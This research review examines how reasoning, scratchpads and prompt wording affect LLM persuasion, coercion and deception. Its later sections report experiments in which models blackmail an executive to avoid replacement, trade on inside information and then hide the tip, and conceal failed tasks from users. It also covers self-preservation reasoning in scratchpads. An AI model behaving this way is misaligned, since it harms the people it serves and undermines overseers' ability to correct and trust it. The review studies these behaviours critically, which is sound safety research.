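| Random tokens, same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion repeated, same length | 70.9% |
| Gemini's thinking on the same question | 32.4% |

The real thinking text raised the persuasion rate by 19.5 points. Padding, a token that software normally uses to fill empty space, raised it by 16.0 points, 82% as much. Repeating the conclusion was more persuasive than the reasoning that led to it.

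These figures weaken Zhao and colleagues' claim that reasoning increases an agent's persuasive power. With this pair, most of the gain occurred without any reasoning. But the test does not prove that length caused 82% of the original gain, because real reasoning and padding could raise the rate in different ways.

The last row shows that content still matters. With Gemini's thinking added, the rate was 13.9 points lower than with no added text. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to flawed or contradictory reasoning. Gemini is a much stronger model than Hunyuan, so its thinking may often have pointed to the right answer, which would undermine the message it accompanied. Gemini's thinking was also the only substitute that did not match the original in length, so the difference in length may account for part of the drop.

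Further tests varied the length of the filler.

| Filler | 20 tokens | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 47.0% | 52.5% | 65.4% | 67.8% |
| Random tokens | 54.7% | 59.2% | 61.8% | 66.2% |
| Repeated conclusion | 62.3% | 66.7% | 75.3% | 77.1% |

The persuasion rate rose with the length of the filler, whatever its content. Adding 20 tokens of padding had almost no effect, while 20 tokens restating the conclusion raised the rate by 16 points. Padding the length of the original thinking text produced the same gain. In another test, the added text was always 362 tokens long, the average length of the real thinking. With one conclusion sentence surrounded by padding, the rate was about 73%. It stayed between 72% and 75% when the sentence was repeated up to ten times or moved to the beginning, middle or end. The model therefore responded to length and to one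 extra statement of the conclusion, but hardly at all to further repetition.

Zhao and colleagues call the effect of length a bias towards longer arguments. Filler may instead reduce the question's influence on the answer, because the question comes before the message in the prompt and filler puts more text between the question and the answer. Researchers could test this by adding the same filler to a message that argues for the right answer. The number of right answers should increase if longer messages persuade the model more, but not if filler only reduces the question's influence.

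The persuasion rate counts an answer changed by random tokens the same as one changed by a good argument. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) separates rational persuasion, which relies on open argument and evidence, from manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how someone decides. Random tokens contain no argument, so they cannot persuade rationally, and the persuasion rate therefore does not measure rational persuasion alone.

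### Reasoning in the persuadee

Models were harder to persuade when their thinking was on, especially when the persuader sent its thinking text. This comparison is better controlled than many others in this field, because both modes used the same message and ended with a one-letter answer. The effect may be larger with shared thinking partly because the persuasion rate started higher and had more room to fall.

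One problem is that the scores with thinking on and off may cover different questions. Each persuadee is scored only on the questions it first answered correctly, and *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) found that turning thinking on changes which questions Hunyuan and Qwen models get right, including some that go from right to wrong.

Suppose a model without thinking knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and guesses the other 40, getting 10 right. With thinking, it knows 80 and guesses the other 20, getting 5 right. In either mode, a persuader gets it to abandon 30% of the answers it knows and 90% of its lucky guesses. The persuasion rate, the share of correct answers it abandons, is then (18 + 9)/70 = 38.6% without thinking and (24 + 4.5)/85 = 33.5% with it. Thinking appears to lower persuasion by 5 points, although the model abandons answers it knows just as often. Zhao and colleagues' smaller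 effect, 3.4 points, could arise this way. Comparing only questions the model answers correctly in both modes would reduce the problem.

Asking models without built-in reasoning to think step by step lowered their persuasion rates only slightly. The rates fell further when the persuadee was told to identify misleading statements in the message, explain why they should not affect its answer, and then give a letter on the last line. This instruction combines reasoning with a warning that the message may be wrong, so either could explain the larger drop. Zhao and colleagues note that the instruction can also stop a model from accepting a useful correction.

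A model that resists one persuasive message may still give in during a longer conversation. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) describes Grok 4.1 correctly naming the skin as the largest organ, then switching to the liver after the user merely suggested that answer. In another of the paper's examples, a Claude 4.5 model's answers deteriorated in the seventh and eighth rounds of pressure.

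### When people read the reasoning

Experiments with human audiences have tested shared reasoning, message length and persuasion strategies. None of those described here compares a persuader with and without private reasoning, so they do not directly test whether the mixed result for private reasoning also holds with people.

Showing people an AI's reasoning makes them more likely to follow its advice. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people decide whether to hire job candidates. Participants decided alone, saw an AI's recommendation and then decided again. In the second half, they also knew how well each candidate's personality fitted the job and that the AI did not have this information. Their final decisions matched the AI's in 77.3% of cases when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and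 81.7% with extensive reasoning.

This 4-point rise isn't directly comparable with the 21-point rise in Zhao and colleagues, because the measures differ. The agreement rate includes people who had already made the same choice as the AI. If first decisions disagreed with the AI in 40% of cases, and all the additional agreement came from those cases, the persuasion rate would have risen by 10 points. The AI was also giving its own recommendation, whereas in Zhao and colleagues it was defending an assigned wrong answer.

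Longer reasoning had no additional effect, which is the bigger contrast with the model experiment. The extensive version added two more lines of reasoning that reached the same recommendation. Since the AI knew only each candidate's education and experience ratings, the additions probably contained few new facts. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), however, longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

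People also respond to the quality of the reasoning, though they miss some faults. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read an AI's moral judgment about a pictured situation, along with its reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound, and some had an error the researchers added.

| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Agreement with the judgment (1–7) |
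|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 |
| Missing a key step | 39.4% | 4.00 |
| Contradicting itself | 69.0% | 3.52 |
| Containing invented details | 66.3% | 3.38 |

Contradictions and inventions clearly lowered agreement, much as Gemini's mismatched reasoning lowered persuasion in Qwen2.5-7B, but a missing step made little difference. Participants had to say whether the reasoning contained an error before they rated their agreement, so they may have read more critically than usual. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024), an earlier experiment with 1,192 people, found that deceptive explanations persuaded people more than deceptive labels alone. Explanations that did not logically support their conclusion were less credible.

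### Length, information and strategy with human audiences

A bare conclusion seems to persuade people much less than it persuaded the small model in the filler test. In one of four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), an AI argued against an answer that the participant had given correctly and confidently. Conversations with GPT-4.5 changed the answer in 42% of cases, while a one-line hint naming the "correct answer" did so in 17%. The comparison with Zhao and colleagues is inexact because their repeated conclusions accompanied a full argument.

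*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on length. AI models tried to change people's views on UK policies, usually in messages of about 294 words that appeared almost instantly. Their effect was about 14 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. It fell by 4.2 points when the researchers limited the AI to about 55 words and made it wait about 92 seconds, as a human debater would. Because the researchers changed length and speed together, this comparison cannot separate their effects.

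It also reduced the number of factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across conversations, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words. Long messages therefore seem to persuade people largely because they contain more claims, and padding adds none. This would also explain why a longer version of the hiring AI's reasoning did not persuade people more. But the claims did not need to be true, and people largely could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

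Neither study gave people meaningless filler, so length alone could still have some effect. But the studies make it unsafe to assume that a result like the one with padding would carry over to human readers.

An instruction about strategy can change the amount of information in a message too. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a study with 76,977 participants, the most effective of eight instructions told the model to provide facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. With GPT-4o, conversations were 41% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message, and with GPT-4.5 they were 52% more persuasive. A conversation lets the model write more and respond to the participant, so this comparison also changes two things at once. *Human Decision-Making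 with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) notes that asking for different persuasive styles generally changes the length of the output.

The advantage of the information prompt did not hold across newer models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people in total. The table shows how many percentage points each model added to the share of people who took its side on immigration or the minimum wage, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation.

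| Experiment | Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| First | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| First | Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| First | GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Second | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Second | Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Second | Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| Second | GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

Chen, Kalla and Le conclude that the prompt helps Claude and Grok but harms GPT. The evidence for the harm is much stronger than the evidence for the benefits. In the first experiment, the difference between two prompts has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so GPT-4.1's loss of 4.4 points is hard to explain by chance, but the other three models' gains of less than 2 points could be due to chance. GPT-5 then showed a loss as well.

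Researchers can also give models and people the same arguments. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark replies that change their view. Only one reply in each pair had changed the poster's view. Eight models played the original poster and judged whether each reply would change their view. The models disagreed with the real poster in 41% to 46% of cases, while random guessing would produce 50% disagreement.

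Longer replies were more persuasive to both people and models. Longer forum replies usually contain more arguments, so this correlation does not show that padding a reply would make it more persuasive. People responded better to replies that introduced new content, while models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post. A model audience may therefore reproduce a broad pattern, such as an advantage for longer arguments, and still predict poorly which argument will persuade a person.

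### A changed answer or a shifted rating

Some of these studies count changed answers and others measure movement on a scale, and the two measures can rank the same messages differently. Suppose people rate their agreement from 0 to 100, and anything above 50 counts as support. One message moves everyone in its audience from 45 to 55. Another moves everyone in its audience from 20 to 45. The first has a persuasion rate of 100% and an average shift of 10 points, while the second has a persuasion rate of 0% and an average shift of 25 points.

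*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) justifies its use of a binary measure on the grounds that it is reproducible across thousands of cases and fits datasets with yes-or-no answers. A binary measure suits factual questions better than opinions, which can shift by degrees.

Zhao and colleagues checked their results on debatable claims with a five-point scale. If a persuadee starts at *E*₀ and moves towards a target *T*, finishing at *E*, its normalised change is

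(*E* − *E*₀) / (*T* − *E*₀)

A move from 2 to 4 when the target is 5 scores 2/3. A score of 1 means the persuadee reached the target, and movement away from the target gives a negative score. The table shows the average scores for Hunyuan-7B as persuadee.

| Persuader | Persuadee's thinking off | Persuadee's thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Hunyuan-7B, thinking on | 0.90 | 0.86 |
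| Hunyuan-7B, thinking off | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Zhao and colleagues cite the first row as evidence that thinking also increases resistance on this scale. In the other three rows, the difference ranges from zero to 0.04, so how much thinking protects against persuasion on opinions may depend heavily on the persuader.

Jones and colleagues measured both changes of answer and changes in confidence in the same people. In their first experiment, participants had four conversations with an AI that was either always right or right half the time, and learned the correct answer after each. In the fifth conversation, the reliable AI changed 95% of answers and the less reliable one 80%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Average confidence moved by 48 points with the reliable AI and 30 with the other, which was. When nearly everyone changes their answer,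 a yes-or-no measure can reveal little difference between a stronger persuader and a weaker one.

The choice of scale also affects whether the AI's record and the format seem to interact. In the experiment with hints, among people who learned the correct answers, an AI that had always been right changed 67% of answers in conversation and 25% with one-line hints. An AI that had always been wrong changed 21% in conversation and 6% with hints. The AI's record therefore made a difference of 46 percentage points in conversation and 19 with hints, which looks like a strong interaction. It looks weaker in terms of odds, the probability of changing an answer divided by the probability of keeping it. A good record multiplied the odds by about 7.6 in conversation and 5.2 with hints. Jones and colleagues' planned analysis used odds and found no significant interaction, while their analysis of confidence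 found one that was barely significant.

A changed answer is weaker evidence of persuasion when the person was unsure to begin with. Jones and colleagues estimate how often someone would switch by chance as (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is their initial confidence from 0 to 1. This gives 50% for someone who is completely unsure and 0% for someone who is certain. In the first experiment, the AI that had been wrong in all four earlier conversations still changed 61% of answers in the fifth, compared with a chance rate of about 40%. In the experiment with hints, 42% of participants changed their answer after a conversation, but the chance rate was only about 2.5% because they began with 95% confidence. If a model is being persuaded, the equivalent baseline is how often it changes its answer when the researcher asks again without any attempt to persuade it.

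Most of these measures record the persuadee's answer immediately after the message. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, and the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A model persuadee that starts a fresh conversation has no record of the message, so its persuasion rate applies only to the conversation containing the message.

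## Does a private scratchpad change coercion and deception, and does its text explain them?

Researchers testing for coercion and deception compare a model's behaviour with and without a private scratchpad, and they read the scratchpad to find out why the model threatened or lied. These uses need different evidence, because the comparison can show that a scratchpad changes how often a model coerces, but not that a particular sentence in it caused a particular threat.

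### An email assistant that faces replacement

Hryszko adapted a scenario from Lynch and colleagues (2025), who had found blackmail rates of up to 96% in some models. The model plays Alex, an AI that runs a fictional company's email system and whose stated goal is to promote the long-term interests of the United States. Among routine emails, Alex finds a plan to replace it with a competing system, a message from an employee who is uneasy about the plan, and evidence that the chief executive is having an affair. Alex can send emails on behalf of anyone in the company.

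A response counts as coercive if the model threatens to expose the affair to prevent its replacement, or uses leaks, sabotage or manipulation. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the responses and had to confirm each coercive verdict in a second check.

Three versions of the prompt differ in one added paragraph. The neutral version gives facts about the company, such as its offices and number of employees. The trusting version tells the model that colleagues have valued its judgment for 18 months. The distrustful version mentions staff doubts about AI and an upcoming performance review. In the first experiment, every model had a scratchpad and ran 200 times per version.

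| Model | Neutral | Trusting | Distrustful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.5% | 19.0% | 37.5% |
| Grok-4 | 5.5% | 4.5% | 7.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The trusting paragraph lowered coercion in Gemini 2.5 Pro by 22.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 14 to 31. The other models coerced too rarely for a useful comparison. Claude Opus 4's two lower rates, for example, represent four and three trials with coercion. Hryszko estimates that detecting a difference that small would take about 10,800 trials per version.

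The trusting paragraph also contains the sentence "You are not being tested or evaluated", so some of its effect could come from changing whether the model treats the situation as a test.

### Does the trusting prompt need the scratchpad?

In a second experiment, Hryszko ran Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without the scratchpad under all three versions, with 100 trials in each cell. (The rate of 42.4% suggests that one cell had only 99.)

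| Version | Coercion with scratchpad offered | Coercion without it | Trials in which the model used the scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 42.0% | 42.4% | 70% |
| Trusting | 20.0% | 35.0% | 27% |
| Distrustful | 37.0% | 42.0% | 40% |

The trusting paragraph lowered coercion by 22 points with the scratchpad and 7.4 points without it. Hryszko concludes that the paragraph needs the scratchpad to have its full effect, and gives a p-value of .018. But that p-value only compares the two trusting cells, 20% and 35%. The claim is about an interaction, so the test has to use all four neutral and trusting cells:

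(20.0 − 35.0) − (42.0 − 42.4) = −14.6 points

The standard error is about 9.4 points, which gives a *z* of about 1.6 and a p-value of about .12. The 95% confidence interval runs from −33.0 to +3.8 points. Measuring the interaction in odds instead of percentage points gives a p-value of about .08, so the result does not depend on the scale.

The first experiment provides another 400 Gemini trials with the scratchpad under the neutral and trusting versions. If the prompts and the model were the same in both experiments, adding these trials gives an interaction of −14.9 points and a p-value of about .06. The evidence therefore somewhat supports Hryszko's claim but does not establish it. A new experiment would need about 320 trials per cell to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of this size.

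Hryszko's explanation is that the model has to work through the trusting context in writing before that context can change its behaviour. This fits poorly with the model using the scratchpad least under the trusting version. At the usual 35% rate, about nine of the 27 trials in which it used the scratchpad would have ended in coercion. Even if writing had prevented all nine, the overall rate would have fallen only to about 26%, not 20%. The remaining gap could be due to chance, or the model may have used the scratchpad mostly in trials that would otherwise have ended in coercion, or the offer may have changed its behaviour even when it wrote nothing.

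Even without a scratchpad, the model could reason in its visible response, because the shared prompt ended with the instruction "Write your reasoning in detail, then take action". The comparison therefore measures the effect of offering a private place to write, along with a promise of secrecy, to a model that can already reason in its response.

*TrustMI* (Lasnier, Froger and colleagues, 2026) changed six open-weight models' trust, meaning how readily they relied on claims they could not verify. It did this by adding a learned pattern to the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. In scenarios adapted from Lynch and colleagues, the strongest reduction in trust brought the rate of harmful actions below 6% in five of the six models. Increasing trust made models more likely to leak documents when an outsider asked for them, but did not increase blackmail.

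This is consistent with Hryszko's result, because a model relying on others is different from its colleagues saying they rely on it. But it counts against the simple account that more trust of any kind makes a model safer.

Newer tests may be unable to settle the question because their scores leave too little room for a difference to show. In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with a longer procedure in which a model names the people affected and states what is uncertain before it decides. They report that scores on their tests of agentic misalignment, the kind of behaviour Lynch and colleagues studied, were already at the limit of the scale, so the tests could not show whether either way of reasoning changed the behaviour.

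### The insider-trading scenario

Scheurer and colleagues (2023) ran an earlier test of removing the scratchpad. GPT-4 acted as a stock trader under pressure to perform. It received a tip about a merger that was not yet public, and its instructions said that management would be unhappy with trades on inside information. According to Jones and Bergen, GPT-4 traded on the tip more often than not. When asked afterwards about inside information, it gave another reason for the trade more than 80% of the time. In one variation, GPT-4 had no scratchpad in which to reason before acting.

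The concealment rate in this scenario is hard to compare across conditions because it covers only the runs in which the model made the trade. Suppose a model trades in 80 of 100 runs with a scratchpad and conceals the tip in 64. In 100 runs without a scratchpad, it trades in 40 and conceals the tip in 36. Removing the scratchpad raises the concealment rate from 80% to 90%, but the share of all runs that end in an illegal trade and a cover-up falls from 64% to 36%. The share of all runs avoids the problem because it includes every run.

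The way researchers develop a scenario can also bias a test that removes the scratchpad. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) explain in *Propensity Inference* that harmful behaviour is often so rare that researchers adjust a scenario until it appears. If researchers do this with the scratchpad in place, they will tend to select a version that happens to produce a high rate in that exact setup. Almost any later change, including removing the scratchpad, would then be likely to lower the rate. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this bias by testing their adjustments on randomly chosen combinations of conditions and randomly chosen models.

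Later researchers have reproduced parts of the scenario. In *Chat Bankman-Fried*, Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues (2024) studied whether models break financial rules, but they did not test deception. Earlier attempts to replicate the trading stage had failed.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) rebuilt the reporting stage for Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and measured how strongly each model favoured denying that it had received inside information, rather than counting sampled reports. This preference was 33 points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when the manager did not already know about the tip, although the size of the effect depended heavily on how the question was phrased. Because the models favoured denial more when it could mislead someone, they were not just giving false answers at random. Neither of these studies repeated the comparison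 with and without a scratchpad.

A required format can also encourage deception. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) studied AI agents that hide problems, such as a failed download, from the user who gave them a task. When the study removed the required format for the final report, three models deceived the user significantly less often, though still in a considerable share of cases. A form with a space for every result may push an agent to invent a result, just as a closed list of actions can force a choice.

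### Reasoning and recommendations to be honest

*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of answer-only and reasoning-first conditions. The researchers gave models dilemmas in which honesty means losing something. In one, a manager praises someone for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake means losing a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The model recommended honesty or deception by choosing A or B. The researchers measured the probability of each letter either immediately or after the model had reasoned for a set number of sentences.

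Models favoured honesty about 80% of the time when they answered immediately. Reasoning first made models in every family tested more likely to recommend honesty, and longer reasoning generally had a larger effect. Reasoning can therefore make a model less cooperative in a one-shot game but more honest in a moral dilemma, perhaps because the game's prompts focus on payoffs while the dilemmas focus on right and wrong. But recommending honesty to someone else is a weaker test than being honest while completing a task of its own.

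Yuan and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning revealed the recommendation. They took equal numbers of texts that led to honest and deceptive recommendations, cut each one before it stated the decision, and asked Gemini 3 Flash to predict the outcome. It was right for about 97% of the honest cases and 53% of the deceptive ones, which they describe as no better than chance for the deceptive cases. They conclude that the texts don't reliably indicate the decision.

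The two figures together show that the texts are more informative than that. With 100 texts of each kind, Gemini would predict deception for 53 of the deceptive cases and 3 of the honest ones, so about 95% of its predictions of deception would be correct. Signs of deception in such a text are therefore worth taking seriously, but their absence is poor evidence that the model will recommend honesty, because about half of the deceptive recommendations follow reasoning that looks honest.

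Yuan and colleagues explain the effect of reasoning partly by proposing that deceptive answers are less stable. When they ran the same dilemma again, deceptive answers changed much more often than honest ones. We would expect some of this difference just because honest answers are more common. If a model had an 80% chance of recommending honesty in every run, a deceptive first answer would change 80% of the time and an honest one 20% of the time. The researchers also found differences inside the models, which this calculation does not explain.

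### What private logs can show

Many researchers read private reasoning without changing it. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had four models play a game in which each player repeatedly chooses to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. Each condition had 80 games. War broke out in 65% of games with two players and an unknown number of rounds, 81.3% with three players, 42.5% when two players could exchange messages, and 100% when they knew there would be ten rounds.

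The private logs match these results. Players facing a known final round often argued that cooperation would unravel from the end, while players who could talk wrote more about trust and reciprocity. Chupilkin uses the logs to link choices to strategic reasoning. However, the prompt listed the action first, then the message, then the reasoning. If the models followed this order, each explanation came after the choice and could not have affected it.

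Each player saw its own past reasoning, so earlier explanations could still influence later rounds. This can hardly matter in the basic two-player game, because nearly every war started before any player had past reasoning to read. The 52 wars began after an average of 0.02 peaceful rounds, or about one peaceful round in total.

An explanation written after a choice can be plausible even if it played no part in the choice. In another of Shkolnikov's experiments, models were told to choose a number secretly and replied only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, so the choice could not yet differ between runs. Random sampling later picked a number, and the models then gave reasons for it.

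The reasoning before an action can also change while the action stays the same. In Hryszko's first experiment, the trusting paragraph cut the share of Claude Opus 4's scratchpads that mentioned leverage or similar strategic ideas from 80% to 40%. Mentions of deception fell from 14.5% to 1%. Yet coercion was almost absent in both conditions. Hryszko argues that safety training suppresses a coercive strategy that remains visible in the scratchpad. The figures would be the same if the model reviewed its options more thoroughly under the neutral prompt but was never close to coercion.

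Some of the scratchpad text may only repeat the prompt. GPT-4o wrote more about colleagues and trust with both the trusting and the distrustful paragraphs, probably because both mention those subjects. Gemini's scratchpads are also hard to interpret because Gemini used them in only some trials, which may differ from the rest.

### Changing the reasoning to see what follows

To find out whether a model's reasoning causes its choice, researchers have to change the reasoning and keep the prompt the same. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), for example, replaces the reasoning with dots or inserts a mistake that implies the opposite answer. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not need the original reasoning text to reach it.

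A change in the answer is harder to interpret, since any disruption might confuse the model. One solution is to make an edit that implies a specific new answer, as in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026), and check whether the model gives that answer. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) adds a placebo, an edit that preserves the meaning and so should not change the answer. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) applies a similar test to checklists and scoring guides that a model fills in before deciding, which closely resemble the structured notes used in negotiation.

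These methods work best when a rule determines what the new answer should be, as in some strategic arguments. For example, if a model cooperates because it calculates that another player is 80% likely to make the same choice, a researcher could change 80% to 20% in its reasoning and check whether it defects. No such rule determines how an edited scratchpad should change a decision to blackmail someone.

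In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore let the model rewrite its own reasoning. They ran four open-weight models in the original scenario by Lynch and colleagues and collected 20 reasoning texts from each that led to blackmail. They cut each text just before a chosen sentence and had the model continue from there 100 times. Some continuations repeated the removed sentence's idea later, so the researchers kept intervening until it no longer returned. They compared the outcomes with those of continuations that included the original sentence.

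Sentences about self-preservation, such as a claim that the model's survival outweighs ethical concerns, had almost no effect on the outcome. They disappeared after one to four interventions, and removing them shifted the distribution of outcomes by only 0.001 to 0.003, measured by KL divergence. For a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, 0.003 corresponds to a change of about four percentage points. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect and were harder to remove.

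Macar and colleagues' results suggest that the sentences about self-preservation in these scratchpads mostly did not drive the decision to blackmail, even though a reader would naturally take them to explain it. The threat of replacement may still have mattered, because the emails about it stayed in the prompt and could affect the model whether or not it wrote about survival. Testing the threat's effect requires changing those emails.

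The same study shows why a failed edit is weak evidence that the reasoning had no influence. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concern. Handwritten sentences, and sentences from other reasoning texts, had effects close to zero on average. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

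One possible reason is that the model notices the tampering, but Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, found that reasoning models had only a slight ability to detect such edits. Macar and colleagues observed that inserted sentences often fitted the surrounding text badly and that the models ignored or soon overrode them. Models could do this without recognising that someone else had written the sentences.

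Reasoning appears to affect behaviour more in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) examines a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 in 250 games against programmed opponents. After each sentence of reasoning, the researchers measured which type of opponent the model favoured and whether it was leaning towards cooperation or defection.

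The model's identification of the opponent settled 29% of the way through a typical text when the opponent always defected, and 88% of the way through when the opponent copied the model's last move. Its choice of action settled at about 98% in both cases, so the model had not fixed its action before it began to reason. Changes in its view of the opponent tended to come before changes in its action, but this order alone does not prove that one caused the other, since an earlier sentence could have influenced both.

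Longer reasoning sometimes led the model to a wrong conclusion. In 94.6% of the rounds in which it misidentified the copying opponent, it had identified that opponent correctly earlier in the text. It did well against an opponent that moved at random, despite rarely identifying it, because defecting is a good response either way. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) also found that models in three other families often did not choose the best action given their beliefs, so a correct description of the opponent in a scratchpad does not guarantee a matching move.

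Text can also influence a decision without explaining it. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model exam questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer. They selected reasoning that led to the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint, and copied longer and longer parts of it into a prompt without the hint. The longer the copied part, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The hint had affected many small choices in the reasoning about what to recall and when to reconsider, so the text helped to cause the answer without showing the hint's role.

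### Does the offer of privacy suggest misconduct?

A prompt that promises secrecy may suggest that there is something to hide. Hryszko's scratchpad instruction said that the model's thoughts would "never be shared with anyone", and the scenario also included a secret about an executive and a reason for the model to use it. A model trained on fiction might continue this prompt as a story about blackmail. In that case, the scratchpad would partly cause the behaviour it was meant to reveal.

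In Hryszko's second experiment, the coercion rate was lower when the model was offered a private scratchpad, slightly under the neutral version and by 15 and 5 points under the other two. The average difference across the three versions was −6.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −14.4 to +0.8, so a substantial increase is unlikely for this model and scenario. This is evidence against the idea that the offer strongly suggests coercion. The offer could still have had two opposing effects, with the promise of secrecy encouraging coercion and the extra reasoning discouraging it.

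Järviniemi and colleagues tested the wording more broadly, with 23 models in 11 scenarios. They varied whether the prompt described the reasoning as private or visible, how it told the model to reason, and the names of the tags around the reasoning. Claims about privacy may matter, but the largest effects on harmful behaviour came from other parts of the prompt: giving the model a goal, creating a conflict between its goal and people's wishes, discouraging actions that people would disapprove of, and telling it to act independently or consult others.

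An instruction that names a strategy does more than give the model room to reason. Shkolnikov wrote one group of prompts with an objective and a reason for concealing the inside information, and another with the same text plus the tactic of presenting the trade as the result of public analysis. Adding the tactic increased the preference for concealment by about 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen when they answered at once, and by about 36 and 29 points when they reasoned first and Shkolnikov cut the reasoning before it stated an answer. Room to reason did not lead the models to the tactic as reliably as being told it. "Think strategically about how to protect your position" is closer to supplying a tactic than "think before you act", so results obtained with the first instruction are weak evidence about the effect of the second.

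Even a neutral request to reason can change a model's answer before it writes anything. Yuan and colleagues found that the request alone sometimes moved a model from deception to honesty. A researcher could separate the effects of the request, the promise of privacy and the writing by offering the same scratchpad with and without the promise, and by adding a condition that includes each instruction but makes the model act immediately.

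## Do results carry over to other formats, wordings and models?

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues rewrote their public goods game as a community project in which the players were members making investments. Llama 3.3 70B contributed an average of 18.8 of its 20 tokens, compared with 18.7 under the original prompt, and never free-rode under either. OpenAI's o1-mini free-rode in 46% of its decisions, down from 69%. The new figures come from a single simulation, so another run might differ. In that run, o1-mini's rate of free-riding did not carry over to the new wording, but the contrast between the two models did.

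### Four kinds of transfer

A result can transfer to a new prompt, format or model in at least four ways:

- **Same rate.** The model cooperates, lies or reaches agreement about as often as before.
- **Same direction of effect.** A change such as adding reasoning still raises the rate, or still lowers it.
- **Same ranking.** The models keep their order, for example from most to least cooperative.
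- **Same conclusion in another task.** A general claim drawn from one test also holds in a test that measures the behaviour differently.

The table below uses invented figures to show how results can carry over in one way but not in another. The first four rows give cooperation rates in a prisoner's dilemma, and the last gives the share of negotiations that end in agreement.

| Test | Model A, answer-only | Model A, reasoning-first | Model B, answer-only | Model B, reasoning-first |
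|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 80% | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Wording 2 | 60% | 40% | 30% | 10% |
| Wording 3 | 50% | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Wording 4 | 80% | 90% | 50% | 60% |
| Negotiation | 40% | 70% | 20% | 50% |

Wording 2 lowers every rate by 20 points, but reasoning still reduces cooperation and Model A still cooperates more than Model B. With wording 3, reasoning has the same effect, but Model B cooperates more than Model A. Wording 4 leaves both answer-only rates unchanged, but reasoning now raises cooperation. The negotiation would contradict a conclusion from the original test that reasoning makes models less willing to cooperate.

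An evaluation can predict how often a deployed agent will misbehave only if the rate it measures carries over to deployment. Most experiments on reasoning and format support a weaker claim about the direction of an effect, which can hold even when the rates change a lot.

### Early evidence from prompt layout

Most early research on whether results carry over measured accuracy on questions with right answers. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) changed only the layout of prompts, such as capital letters, spacing, punctuation and the style of list labels. With ten random layouts for each of 53 tasks, the median gap between the highest and lowest accuracy was 7.5 percentage points, and in one case the gap for Llama 2 13B was 76 points.

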